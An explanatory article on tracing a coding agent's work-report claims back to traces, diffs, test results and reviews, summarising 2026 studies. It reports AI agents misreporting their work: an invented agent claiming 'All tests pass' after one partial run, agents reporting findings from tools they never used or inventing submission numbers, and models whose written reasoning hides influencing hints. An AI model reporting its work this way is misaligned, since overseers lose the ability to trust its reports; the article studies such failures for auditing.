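# Tracing an AI agent's conclusions back to the evidence behind them

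## What an agent's work leaves behind

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a file editor, a web search or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). When it finishes, it usually hands over a work report, a short written account of what it did and what resulted, such as a bug fixed, a table computed or a question answered. Tracing an agent's conclusions back to their evidence means linking each *claim*, or checkable statement in the report, to the specific record that supports it, so that someone who did not watch the work can still inspect it.

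Most research on this concerns coding agents, probably because programming already produces many records. Version-control software keeps every saved change to a file, test programs print their results, and reviewers write their comments next to the code. Much of the research appeared in 2026, often as preprints that had not been peer-reviewed.

### A small task from request to report

In this invented example, the owner of an online shop in Chicago notices that orders placed late on the last evening of a month appear under the next month in the sales reports, and asks a coding agent to fix this. The shop's software stores times in UTC, the international reference time, so an order placed at 21:30 on 31 January is stamped 03:30 on 1 February.

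The agent begins with a plan, which it writes itself: "I'll find where the reports assign orders to months, convert the times to the shop's time zone, add a test and run the full test suite." Then it starts calling tools. The software around the model, which developers call a scaffold or harness, carries out each call and logs it together with the result. This log is the trace. Shortened, it looks like this:

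```
 1  search "strftime"                  -> reports/export.py, reports/dashboard.py
 2  read   reports/export.py           -> 48 lines
 3  edit   reports/export.py           -> ok
 4  edit   tests/test_export.py        -> ok
 5  run    pytest tests/test_export.py -> 1 failed, 6 passed
 6  edit   reports/export.py           -> ok
 7  run    pytest tests/test_export.py -> 7 passed
 8  run    git commit; git push; gh pr create -> pull request 41 opened
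 9  run    gh pr view 41 --comments    -> 1 comment
10  edit   reports/export.py           -> ok
11  run    git commit; git push        -> pushed
```

On lines 8 and 11 the agent uses git, the version-control program, to save a version of the code (a "commit") and send it to the hosting site GitHub. Line 8 also opens a pull request, a proposed code change submitted for review. From the saved versions git can compute a diff, the exact lines added to and removed from the files. For `export.py`, between the original and the final version, the diff is:

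```diff
+from datetime import timezone
+from zoneinfo import ZoneInfo
+
+SHOP_TZ = ZoneInfo("America/Chicago")
+
 def month_of(order):
-    return order.placed_at.strftime("%Y-%m")
+    placed = order.placed_at
+    if placed.tzinfo is None:
+        placed = placed.replace(tzinfo=timezone.utc)
+    return placed.astimezone(SHOP_TZ).strftime("%Y-%m")
```

The test result is the "7 passed" on line 7. The test program, pytest, prints it, and the scaffold copies it into the trace. One of the seven is a new test that the agent wrote to check that the order stamped 1 February, 03:30 counts towards January.

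Once the pull request is open, an automatic reviewer, also a language model, reviews the first version and comments that `astimezone` raises an error when a time has no time zone, so older orders will crash the export. The comment is wrong, because Python has treated such times as local to the machine it runs on since version 3.6. The agent adds a check for these times anyway (line 10), pushes a second version and writes its work report: "Late orders now count towards the right month in the sales reports. I converted the times to the shop's time zone, added a test and addressed the review comment. All tests pass."

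The trace supports most of that message, but it contains no run of the full test suite. Both test runs covered a single file of tests, and the second came before the last edit. The search on line 1 also found `dashboard.py`, which the agent never opened.

### Logged and narrated records

The agent writes the plan and the work report, while the scaffold writes the trace. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, a study of coding agents, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) call the plan and report together the "narrative layer" and check both against the tool calls logged in the trace.

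| Record | Who or what writes it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Stated plan | The agent | What the agent announced it would do |
| Trace | The scaffold | That a command ran, and what it returned |
| Diff | Version-control software | Which text changed between two versions |
| Test result | The test program | How one version behaved under the conditions tested |
| Review comment | A human or AI reviewer | What the reviewer judged about one revision |
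| Work report | The agent | What the agent asserts about its work |

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 71 works, applies a similar distinction to the connections between records. The scaffold logged both the command on line 7 and its output, so the connection between them is *instrumented*. If a reviewer reads the output and judges that it supports the claim about late orders, the connection between the output and the claim is *inferred*. If the agent cites the test run in its report, the connection is *declared*. The survey ranks this as the weakest origin for a connection, because a citation may not support the statement it accompanies.

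The agent still influences what the log contains. It chooses which commands run and how they are worded, and it wrote the commit message in line 8 just as it wrote the final report. Some scaffolds also store the model's written reasoning between steps. Wang and colleagues treat this reasoning as text the model emitted, not as an observation of the computation behind the output. A model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored note it never mentions.

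Logging also doesn't protect a record against later changes. None of the descriptions of monitoring and provenance systems that the survey compares mentions signing or any other safeguard that would expose tampering, so a reader has to trust whoever keeps the log. This matters most in an audit, where the reader and the keeper are often different parties.

### What each record can bear

A trace gives its strongest evidence about simple actions. In one real session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand, the agent reported posting a review comment on pull request 22, and the log holds a single command that does exactly this. Readers can go wrong when they infer more from a command's output than it shows. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran Biome, a tool for finding errors and bad formatting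 in code, through a filter that kept only lines containing "Checked". The log showed "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." Later validation found a formatting error. Biome can print this same line alongside error messages, which the filter would have dropped. The trace accurately recorded the command and the line it returned, but that line did not establish that the code had passed the check.

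A diff records exactly how the text of the code changed, but not how the code behaves. In the constructed task, the diff shows that `month_of` now converts times to the shop's zone. It doesn't show whether the dashboard groups orders by the same faulty rule, because it contains only what changed.

When an agent reports a test result, which version of the code it tested matters as much as whether the test passed. Line 7 shows seven tests passing on the first version of the fix, but there is no test result for the second version. The test conditions matter too. The agent's new test checks a time on one winter evening and doesn't check any time that lacks a time zone. Yang and colleagues found real cases of both problems. One agent rebuilt a plugin for OpenCode, a coding tool, and tested its start-up in isolation, with a mock client in place of the real services. The test passed in 19 milliseconds,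 but the plugin hung when the user next tried to start it. Another agent pushed a fix to a live service and got back a healthy status, but the status listed an older commit, and the new build had not started.

A review comment is often an outside check, but it is still a judgement and can be wrong. The reviewer in the constructed task is wrong about Python, and it never saw the second version. Human reviewers make mistakes too, but AI reviewers can also produce "hallucinated" content, meaning statements that the code change does not support. Yang and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues (2025) on this problem in generated review comments and commit messages.

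The plan is the weakest evidence about the work, and it isn't always clear which text is the plan. Some scaffolds give the agent a task-list tool, and the agent may also announce its next steps in prose. In 535 sessions with both, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured an average overlap between the two of only 0.275, where 1 is full agreement. The task list usually comes early and follows the user's request, whereas the prose plan tends to come after the agent has read some code and covers just the next few steps.

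### Why so much rests on the report

Even with all these records at hand, a developer is unlikely to ignore the work report, because agents can now work unattended. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that runs in the background, in its own temporary environment, for up to 59 minutes at a stretch. It changes code, runs tests, writes the commit messages and can open the pull request. An automation can start it on a schedule or when somebody files an issue, so a person doesn't even have to be there at the start.

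GitHub says transparency improves because every step happens in a commit and can be viewed in the logs. That is fair, but reviewers see the agent's description of the change first and must take an extra step to reach the logs. From the command line, for example, users run a command to look up the agent session behind a pull request and add an option to see its log.

The volume of such work has grown very quickly. According to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese summary of GitHub's yearly survey of activity on its site, *Octoverse* (28 October 2026), over 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. That was 110 million pull requests in one month. About 87% of them changed more than one file, compared with 79% of pull requests with no detected agent involvement, and developers merged 90% within two weeks, compared with about 86%.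 At this volume, reviewers probably don't retrace many runs step by step, though a fast merge doesn't show that anyone read carelessly. Developers do use summaries to decide what to inspect.

Another agent often reads a work report too. A long task can outlast one session, and the next session starts without the earlier conversation. As Yang and colleagues point out, that session depends on records of what was already done, so a mistaken claim that passes review can become a premise for later work.

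### SWE-chat

Several of the studies that compare agents' reports with their logs use one public corpus, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). It contains coding sessions from real developers working in their own projects, including the human prompts that earlier collections of agent runs mostly lacked. The data come through Entire, an open-source tool that launched publicly on 10 February 2026. When a developer installs it and opts in, Entire saves a transcript of every agent session on a separate branch of the project's repository (its store of code and version history). It also ties each stored checkpoint to a commit and marks which lines the human wrote and which the agent wrote.

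The researchers find these branches by searching public GitHub repositories, then download the transcripts and sort them into tables of prompts, replies, tool calls and tool results. They keep only repositories whose licences allow redistribution, and remove personal data and credentials. Each SWE-chat session contains both the agent's prose and the scaffold's log of the same work.

The corpus keeps growing, so counts differ between papers. The release that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contains 5,851 sessions, 355,942 tool calls and 14,459 commits from 205 repositories. The agents do more than fix bugs. In the analysis by Baumann and colleagues, the most common specific request is to understand existing code (19% of prompts), and about a third of tool calls are shell commands. In 40.8% of sessions the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, a share that had doubled within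 three months. Developers presumably know the code least in these sessions and so have the greatest need for the report.

SWE-chat is still an unusual sample. Its sessions come from early adopters of a new tool who were willing to publish them, and it contains no company's private code. Somewhat under 20% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 82.9% of sessions in the release that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, so a finding about "coding agents" from this corpus is largely about one product.

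The corpus also leaves out sessions in which the developer threw away everything the agent produced, because those session logs never get committed. Baumann and colleagues expect this to inflate their figures for success and efficiency. It may also make agents' false reports about their work look rarer than they are, though this is a guess, since false reports in the missing sessions can't be counted.

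Even a complete transcript leaves some questions about the work unanswered, because researchers cannot restore the original machine, its running services or its unsaved files from a log. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims from SWE-chat that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. For 56 of these claims, the records did not show the state of the work clearly enough to classify what had gone wrong.

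## What it means to trace a conclusion to its evidence

The shop agent's report ends with "All tests pass", and its trace has eleven lines. Nothing in either record links that sentence to a particular line, so the reader has to work out which line it is connected to and how. The sentence could have come from line 7, where seven tests passed, even if that line isn't a good enough reason to believe it. Wang and colleagues define the possible kinds of link, with the aim that two people reading the same trace separately would draw the same links. They describe tracing a claim as following recorded links from it back to evidence, and knowing what each link asserts and who or what added it.

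### A run as a graph

Wang and colleagues represent a run as a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by labelled arrows called edges. Some nodes are pieces of content that a reader can compare with other content, such as a file, a tool's output, a stored memory or a claim. Others are events, such as a tool call or a reasoning step, which have an actor and a start and end time. One log line often contains both. For example, line 7 of the shop trace becomes an event (the test run) and a piece of content ("7 passed"), with an edge from the run to the text it produced.

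Formally, the graph is G = (V, E, τ, λ, α), where V is the set of nodes and E is the set of edges. τ gives each node its type, and λ gives each edge one of nine relations. α holds further details, such as timestamps and whether an edge is instrumented, inferred or declared. Several edges can join the same two nodes, so if an agent cites a test run for a claim and a reviewer later judges that the run supports it, the graph keeps two separate Support edges.

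| Relation | Holds when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Support | One content, taken as given, is a good enough reason to accept a claim or take a step | "7 passed" supports "the export tests passed on the first version" |
| Contradict | Two contents can't both be true of the same moment | The reviewer's comment and Python's documentation |
| Invalidate | Later evidence, at least as authoritative, removes the grounds for a claim, memory or step | A "page not found" reply and a planned call to that address |
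| Derive | One content is a copy, summary or other transformation of another | "All tests pass" derives from "7 passed" |
| Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without the item | The edit on line 3 and the file names that the search found |
| Trigger | A step would not have happened at all without the item | The review comment and the edit on line 10 |
| Use | The scaffold supplied the item to the step | The test run on line 7 and the first version of `export.py` |
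| Generate | The step produced the item | The test run on line 7 and "7 passed" |
| Update | A new version replaces an old one in the same place | The second version of `export.py` and the first |

These relations differ in how they can be identified. An ordinary log contains Use and Generate. Depend-on concerns what would have happened otherwise, so identifying it takes an experiment or a way to track information flow. Trigger usually does too, unless the scaffold itself starts a step in response to an event. No log, however detailed, records Support, so someone has to read both contents and judge whether one is a strong enough reason for the other, using a threshold fixed in advance. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that a developer who wants an auditable agent should spend money on the ability to rerun it and on a procedure for judging support, because logging every word the model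 produces would supply neither.

### The support view

Checking whether an agent's claims are justified requires only part of the graph. Wang and colleagues define a smaller graph, computed from the full one, and call it evidence tracing. It keeps every Support, Contradict, Invalidate and Derive edge and drops the other five relations, along with details such as who acted, how long a step took and how often the agent retried.

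The support view also contains *candidate* links, which the full graph lacks. The computation adds one from an item to a claim when content could have flowed between them through some step of the run and nobody has yet recorded a Support or Invalidate edge for that pair. It finds these routes by following Derive and Generate edges forwards and Use edges backwards. For example, when the model wrote its report, the scaffold supplied it with "7 passed", so a route runs from that output, through the writing step, to "All tests pass".

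A candidate link therefore means only that the content was available and may have contributed. When the model writes its report, the scaffold typically supplies it with most of the earlier conversation. If the graph records all of that as Use, nearly every tool output in the run gets a candidate link to nearly every claim. These links do little more than identify the pairs that a checker still needs to judge.

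In a worked example by Wang and colleagues, the full graph has twenty edges. The support view keeps seven of them and adds four candidate edges. One candidate edge runs from a stored memory to the final answer. Newer evidence has contradicted that memory, so an auditor can see that discredited information may have reached the answer. But the view no longer shows that a tool call depended on an argument taken from an earlier claim, which a safety analyst would want to know. It also can't be used to rebuild the run, because many different runs produce the same view.

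### Citation, relevance, support, contradiction and omission

Suppose the shop agent had cited line 7 for its sentence "All tests pass". Line 7 records a test result, so it is relevant, but it doesn't support the sentence because the run covered only one file of tests and came before the last edit. Nothing in the trace contradicts the sentence either. The failure on line 5 concerns earlier code, so it is consistent with a later pass. The report also leaves out evidence in the trace, such as the search result naming `dashboard.py`, which bears on whether the sales reports are now right.

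Wang and colleagues define the possible mismatches. A *citation error* is a cited source that doesn't support the claim. An *attribution gap* is a source that supports the claim but that the agent doesn't cite. An *omitted* item is evidence that was available during the run but supports no claim in the answer. Omission in this sense differs from the share of logged actions that a report leaves unmentioned.

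Research agents, which search the literature and write long reports, make the difference between relevance and support especially important. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, explain how the two get mixed up. These agents usually find sources by converting texts into lists of numbers and looking for lists that lie close together. A paper showing that a treatment works and a paper showing that it doesn't will both lie close to the claim that it works, because they mention the same things. Closeness is also symmetric, while support runs in one direction only. Rasheed and colleagues propose measuring two quantities separately:

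- Coverage = claims with a complete recorded path to a source ÷ all claims
- Soundness = citations whose source supports the claim ÷ all citations

An agent could score 1 on coverage and 0 on soundness by giving every claim a well-recorded path to a source that doesn't support it.

Rasheed and colleagues also describe an agent whose results contradicted its conclusion. The AI Scientist, an automated research system, tried to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network. Its method was more accurate but used 23% more computation and took 18% longer. The finished paper still reported "improved training efficiency". The logs contained the code and the results but didn't show which result the claim was based on, and independent evaluators needed hours to reconstruct what had happened.

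### What an observation can establish

Even with a complete trace, somebody has to decide what each entry can show. Bousetouane (2026) argues in *EIO-Agents* that a trace records what happened but does not define what an observation means. If a user's message contains a malicious instruction, its entry in the trace shows that somebody attempted an attack, but not that the agent obeyed.

His proposed standard therefore fixes in advance which records can demonstrate an agent's behaviour. It distinguishes 110 combinations of evidence type and source. Eleven of these suffice on their own, and three more count only if the claim also cites the agent's own matching tool call. In the shop task, a checker who looked only at "7 passed" might accept "All tests pass", but this condition would require them to cite the command as well, which names a single test file.

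Bousetouane's standard labels a claim "PROVEN" when it meets three conditions. Code or an identified person must have decided it, it must cite at least one record of the permitted kind at a precise location, and the observation must either match the behaviour in question exactly or recur in every repeat test. A panel of language models can't make a claim PROVEN, even unanimously, because Bousetouane argues that agreement among models raises confidence in an interpretation but doesn't supply a missing tool call. The drawback is that some failures, such as an invented medical fact, may be detectable only by judging meaning, so he sends those to a person. Wang and colleagues are less strict and accept a model's judgement of support as long as everyone reports it as inferred.

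Bousetouane states that the label PROVEN means proven under these rules, not ground truth, because both the archive and a check written in code can be wrong. He works for ProofAgent.ai, the company that created the standard, and independent implementations are still on its list of future steps.

### When support and influence come apart

Whether evidence supports a conclusion depends only on what the two say, so someone who knows nothing about the run can judge it. The output "7 passed" would support a claim about the export tests even if the agent had never looked at it. Reading the evidence and the conclusion isn't enough to tell whether one influenced the other, because that depends on what happened during the run.

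A tool's output can affect an agent's decision without justifying its conclusion. The search on line 1 returned two file names, and the agent would have edited a different file if the list had been different. But a list of file names is not evidence that late orders now count towards the right month. Wang and colleagues would record Use and Depend-on edges between the search output and the edit, but no Support edge from the output to the claim.

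A false memory can still trigger and support an action. Suppose a note from an earlier session wrongly tells the agent to rebuild all old exports after every change, and the agent runs the rebuild command. The note triggered the command even though it was false. It also supported the command, because the test for Support takes the note's content as given, and the command would be justified if the note were true. A Support edge by itself therefore doesn't establish that the evidence is true. A note that merely read "rebuilt the exports last time" could prompt the same command without justifying it. When somebody discovers the mistake, they add Contradict and Invalidate edges and leave the Trigger edge in place, so the graph records both the note's effect and its falsehood.

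Agents often act on false records. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) corrupted the results that three tools returned to 14 models. On average, the agents adopted the corrupted result 68.0% of the time for web search and more than a third of the time for each of the other two tools. Agents sometimes questioned the result in their written reasoning, or even stated the correct answer there.

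A citation is most deceptive when it supports a true claim but the model didn't use the source to reach that claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then finds a document containing that fact and cites it. The citation is correct, but it misleads readers about the answer's origin, which was the model's training and not the document.

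Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how loosely a model's citations can be connected to its answers. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a question and five passages and had it cite one passage for each sentence. Then they copied four words of the model's answer into a passage it hadn't cited and asked again. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still there.

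The model cited the passage containing the planted words for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a fourth set based on web pages. Without the planted words the rate was zero, because the researchers had chosen passages that the model didn't cite. Three search agents trained from the same model did no better. The experiment shows that surface wording can affect what a model cites, but it can't show where the answer came from. The researchers also switched off the agents' own searching, so the results don't measure how the agents cite during a full task.

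Similar mismatches occur when agents use tools. In one case in *AgentAbstain* (2026), researchers removed the tool for reading a student's financial-aid application. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o called other tools and reported their conclusions as if they had read the application. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) describes a more benign case, in which agents ran a chemistry simulator that writes long reports. In one test condition, three GPT-5 models did not open the simulator's report in 42–60% of runs. They answered from smaller output files of their own, which held the same value with more digits. A link from such an answer to the simulator's report could support the answer but misrepresent what the agent read.

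Timing can also matter. Wang and colleagues put no time condition on Support, so if somebody ran the shop's full test suite on the final code next week and it passed, that result would support "All tests pass". *From Evidence to Action* (2026) is stricter about actions that change something in the world. It counts such an action as unsupported if the agent hadn't obtained the required evidence beforehand, even if the action succeeds. An inspector could use next week's result to check whether the code works, but not whether the agent was entitled to its claim.

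### Testing influence by running the agent again

The natural way to test whether an item influenced a run is to remove it, rerun the agent from that point and compare the results. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) did this for every passage an agent read while answering 1,000 questions by searching Wikipedia, which gave 23,322 observations. After each deletion, they checked whether the final answer got worse, whether the next search found less of the needed evidence and whether the agent took more turns. They also tested each passage alone by giving it to a model with the question and measuring whether it improved the answer.

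The two measures were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.026. Of the passages the agent read, 35.7% helped the run but didn't help a model that read them in isolation. For example, the agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. It found a passage that named her as Linda Lingle but didn't mention a party. It could then use the name to search for the passage that did.

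This is good evidence that a document's influence is hard to guess from its contents. It is weaker evidence about support, because the Lingle passage supports a premise the answer needs, even though it can't answer the question alone. The results also come from one small model, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues warn that a skew in the scores for isolated reading limits what can be concluded from the 35.7% figure. With a different measure for isolated reading, the figure was 27.2%.

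A language model may also act differently on a rerun even if nothing has changed. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which studies why agents fail, controls for this. It restores the situation just before a chosen step, substitutes a different action and lets the agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates, so the substitute gets no credit for successes that rerunning alone would have produced. The method needs an environment that behaves identically every time, which sessions such as those in SWE-chat usually don't have.

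A deeper problem is that redrawing a step and rerunning everything after it may fail to distinguish a useless step from a decisive one. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) demonstrates this with a toy example. The first step has no effect on anything. A retrieval step then returns 0 or 1 at random, and a later step copies that value nine times in ten and otherwise reverses it. The outcome is the average of the two values. Suppose both values were 1 in a particular run, so the outcome was 1. If a tester redraws the first step and reruns everything after it, the expected outcome falls to 0.5, because the retrieval is redrawn too. Redrawing the retrieval itself produces the same fall.

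The tester can fix this by replaying the later steps with the same random draws as before, so that the useless step scores exactly zero. But in the one run in ten where the later step reversed the value, the retrieval also scores zero. One value is always 1 and the other always 0, so the outcome is 0.5 whatever the retrieval returns. The retrieval still directly supplies half of that outcome, so a zero effect doesn't show that a step did nothing.

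Mahale also redraws a step's action instead of deleting the step, because deletion puts the agent in a situation it wouldn't normally meet. But if the model would choose the same action every time, the step scores zero however important the action was. His paper is a single-author draft and hadn't yet tested the methods on a deployed system, but neither limitation affects the arithmetic of the example.

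### Why a model's stated reasons don't settle it

It would take much less work to ask the agent what influenced it, or to read the reasoning it wrote along the way. Researchers have tested whether written reasoning reveals what influenced an answer by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that favours one answer. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

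*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which reports those figures, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 498 questions and six types of hint. Low rates weren't universal. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint 39.7% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 89.9%, with the other models in between. A simple keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of their final answers. This matters for work reports because they are final answers too. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Multiple-choice questions are also far simpler than an agent's task.

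A model's written reasoning can still steer what it does next, though other influences may also steer it without appearing in the text. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers transplanted reasoning that led to a different action. The model then gave that action a probability of about 0.60 to 0.67, against 0.13 to 0.17 for the competing action. Inserting a neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cases.

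Two further papers test for this gap directly. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one reasoning step with a contradictory one and reruns the agent from there to see whether the answer depended on that step. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts a hint into the model's reasoning, compares its answer with the one it gives without the hint, and then asks it to explain the change. Both tests show influence by comparing runs, so a model's explanation remains a declared link until someone checks it this way.

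### From claim to record, and from record to report

Checking a report can start from either end. Here is the part of the shop agent's graph that bears on "All tests pass", with the relation in the middle column:

```
test run (line 7)     Use        export.py, version 1
test run (line 7)     Generate   "7 passed"
review comment        Trigger    edit (line 10)
edit (line 10)        Generate   export.py, version 2
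export.py, version 2  Update     export.py, version 1
writing the report    Use        "7 passed"
writing the report    Generate   "All tests pass"
"7 passed"            Derive     "All tests pass"
```

And this is its support view, before anyone has judged support:

```
"7 passed"            Derive     "All tests pass"
"7 passed"            Candidate  "All tests pass"
export.py, version 1  Candidate  "All tests pass"
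```

A checker who starts from the claim first spells out that it requires a run of the full test suite on the final version with no failures. The checker then compares this requirement with the "7 passed" output that the candidate links point to, and finds that the run covered only one test file. The run also tested an outdated version, but the checker can see this only in the full graph. The support view omits version 2 of the file because its only edges were Generate and Update, which the view drops.

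The claim is unsupported, though it may still be true. Running the full suite would settle that. The records do support a narrower sentence, "The seven export tests passed before my last edit." The original claim is derived from the test output but goes beyond it, so it is a case of Derive without Support.

A checker who starts from the record takes each line of the trace and looks for a claim that refers to it. In the shop agent's report, "I converted the times to the shop's time zone" refers to the edits on lines 3 and 6, "added a test" to line 4, "All tests pass" to line 7, and "addressed the review comment" to lines 9 and 10. Nothing in the report refers to lines 1, 2, 5, 8 or 11. By this count, the report omits 5 of 11 actions, or 45%.

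Most of these gaps are harmless, since few readers need to know that the agent opened a file or pushed its changes. But the unopened `dashboard.py` appeared in line 1, and a checker looking only for evidence about "All tests pass" would have had no reason to examine that line. The percentage doesn't show that this line matters more than the others.

Checking in only one direction misses problems that checking in the other would find. A report that said only "I added a test" would pass a check from claim to record, even though it leaves out almost everything. A check from record to claim would catch that omission, but it would pass a report that covered all eleven lines and still ended with a false conclusion.

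### Why a summary isn't sufficient for inspection

These distinctions make it possible to state the case against relying on an agent's summary alone:

1. The agent under inspection wrote the summary.
2. The summary leaves out most of what the agent did.
3. Some of its claims go beyond what the records establish.
4. A reader can't tell from the text which claims those are.

Therefore the summary is not sufficient evidence for inspecting the work.

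The first premise holds for every work report, even an honest one. It matters because the agent also chooses what to mention, so a misunderstanding that spoiled the work can shape the report too. Whether the second premise holds depends on how one counts. Researchers can measure it, but it proves little by itself, because every summary leaves things out and an omission matters only when it would have changed the reader's verdict, as `dashboard.py` might. The claims that Yang, He and colleagues collected from SWE-chat establish the third premise, but they don't show how common such claims are.

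The fourth premise matters most. "All tests pass" reads the same whether or not the agent ran the full test suite, so a reader can't pick out the unsupported claims by how they look, check those and trust the rest. Invented details can also look like evidence. In another *AgentAbstain* case, a disaster-relief task, Gemini 3 Flash made no tool calls but reported 1,200 bottles of water, 450 medical kits and a submission number for a submission that didn't exist.

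One objection is that people rightly rely on testimony all the time. A doctor acts on a laboratory's result without repeating the test, because the laboratory has a good record. Likewise, if an agent's reports are usually right, then its report is evidence.

The value of an agent's testimony depends on how often the agent makes the same claim when it is false. Suppose the code passes the full test suite after 80% of an agent's tasks, and the agent writes "All tests pass" after every one of those tasks and after a quarter of the others. The sentence then appears after 85% of tasks (80% plus a quarter of 20%) and is true in 80 of every 85 cases, so reading it should raise a reader's confidence that the tests pass from 80% to about 94%. If the agent wrote the sentence after every task, reading it should leave that confidence at 80%.

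That rate can't be measured from the reports alone, because true and false reports read alike. Somebody has to take a sample of finished tasks, run the full suite or open the traces, and compare the results with the reports. The laboratory earned its reputation the same way, through repeat tests and outside inspections. Users sometimes learn how reliable an agent is from later results, such as code that breaks after a month. This also checks the report against something outside it, but it is slow and rarely exposes a false claim about what the agent did, such as having read a file.

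The reply doesn't rule out trust. Once somebody has measured the rate, a reader needn't check every report, and for low-stakes work 94% may be plenty. But a new model, a different scaffold or an unfamiliar kind of task could change the rate, and an agent that is reliable about which files it edited may be less reliable about whether the bug is gone. An average also doesn't show which reports are false. Even if the shop's owner knew that 6% of these sentences are false, she would still have to open the trace to find out that her agent ran only one file of tests.

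## What a summary leaves out

The shop agent's report left out 5 of its 11 logged actions. Reports from real work leave out a much larger share. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the agent's final message with the log in 5,115 SWE-chat sessions and found that, on average, the claims in the message left out 90.6% of the logged actions.

Much of that figure results from the reports being short. It is also weak evidence of whether an inspector would have needed the missing actions. Other researchers have tested this by giving a reader the summary with and without the trace.

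### Putting the plan, log and report into the same terms

A sentence such as "I'll update the handler" can't be compared directly with a logged command, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich turn the plan, the log and the report into lists of actions, each assigned one of six types: read, write, execute, network, orchestrate (managing task lists or other agents) and other. A fixed rule determines the type of each tool call. For prose, a language model picks out the separate steps and claims, and keywords in each determine its type. When the researchers checked 171 extracted plan steps by hand, 33 were not in the agent's text, which was within the error they had decided beforehand to accept.

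The shop task would look like this if every shell command counts as "execute" and the report's first sentence, which names no action, drops out:

```
plan    read, write, write, execute
log     read, read, write, write, execute, write,
        execute, execute, execute, write, execute
report  write, write, write, execute
```

The translation loses a lot of detail. The shop agent planned to run the full test suite but ran only one file of tests, and both the plan and the action count as "execute".

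### How much of the log the report mentions

The first measure is:

Omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to ÷ all logged actions)

Each claim can match at most one action. A claim that names a file or command matches the first log entry containing that name. A language model matches most of the other claims to actions, but it agreed poorly with a human on whether the log supported them.

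The mean omission was 0.906 and the median 0.949. But the median session had 59 actions and the median report only four claims. Four claims can match at most four actions, so a report of that length on a session of that length can't score below 1 − 4/59, or about 0.93, even if every claim is precise and true. The observed median is what three matched actions out of 59 would give. The typical report therefore seems to come within about one action of the best score its length allows. (The mean is below 0.93 because a few claims cover more of a short log.)

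The matching rule also counts some actions as omitted when a reader would consider them covered. If an agent edits one file ten times and reports "I rewrote the export", nine of the edits count as omitted. The shop agent's report has five claims, so its omission under this rule would be at least 6/11, or 55%. It was 45% when a claim could cover several actions.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a report mentioning every action would be as long as the log, and say their finding is how much shorter the reports are. That is fair, but a score of 0.906 isn't evidence that agents report carelessly.

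A developer couldn't use a thin report as a warning sign that the work has gone wrong. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich write in their abstract that neither omission nor a reader's ability to reconstruct the log depended on whether the session later needed human correction. Their results do show a small difference in omission, which was 1.6 percentage points higher when the developer later changed or removed lines that the agent had written (95% interval 0.6 to 2.5 points). In a session with 59 actions, that is about one extra unmentioned action. They report no such test for reconstruction.

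### Reconstructing the log from the report

To measure what a reader could recover, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the action types that the report implied. They told it not to add actions just because a competent agent would probably have taken them. They then compared the number of actions of each type with the log, using a score called F1:

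F1 = 2 × matching items ÷ (items in the model's list + actions in the log)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Across 5,289 sessions, the mean score was 0.202 and the median was 0.143. The researchers describe this as recovering about a fifth of the agent's actions.

The median F1 is easy to misread because F1 isn't the share of actions recovered, and it depends heavily on length. If the model lists four actions, all correct, for a log of 59, it has recovered 7% of the log, but its F1 is 8/63, or about 0.13, which is slightly below the observed median. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reject a formula of the same form elsewhere in their paper because it can't exceed roughly 0.13 for reports and logs of these lengths, but the same objection applies here. The result shows that a reader can't tell from the report how often the agent read, edited or ran something, though not that the reader would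 misunderstand what kind of work the agent did.

### When the report resembles the plan

An agent might also describe what it had planned to do instead of what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich connect this possibility to Lucy Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), which argued that people use plans as a resource while they improvise, and that their actions seem to have followed a plan largely because they are reconstructed that way afterwards.

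They first measure how far the agent departed from its plan. Let P, L and R be the lists of action types for the plan, log and report, and let |P| be the number of items in P. LCS(P, L) is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest list of items that appears in both P and L in the same order, with gaps allowed. Then:

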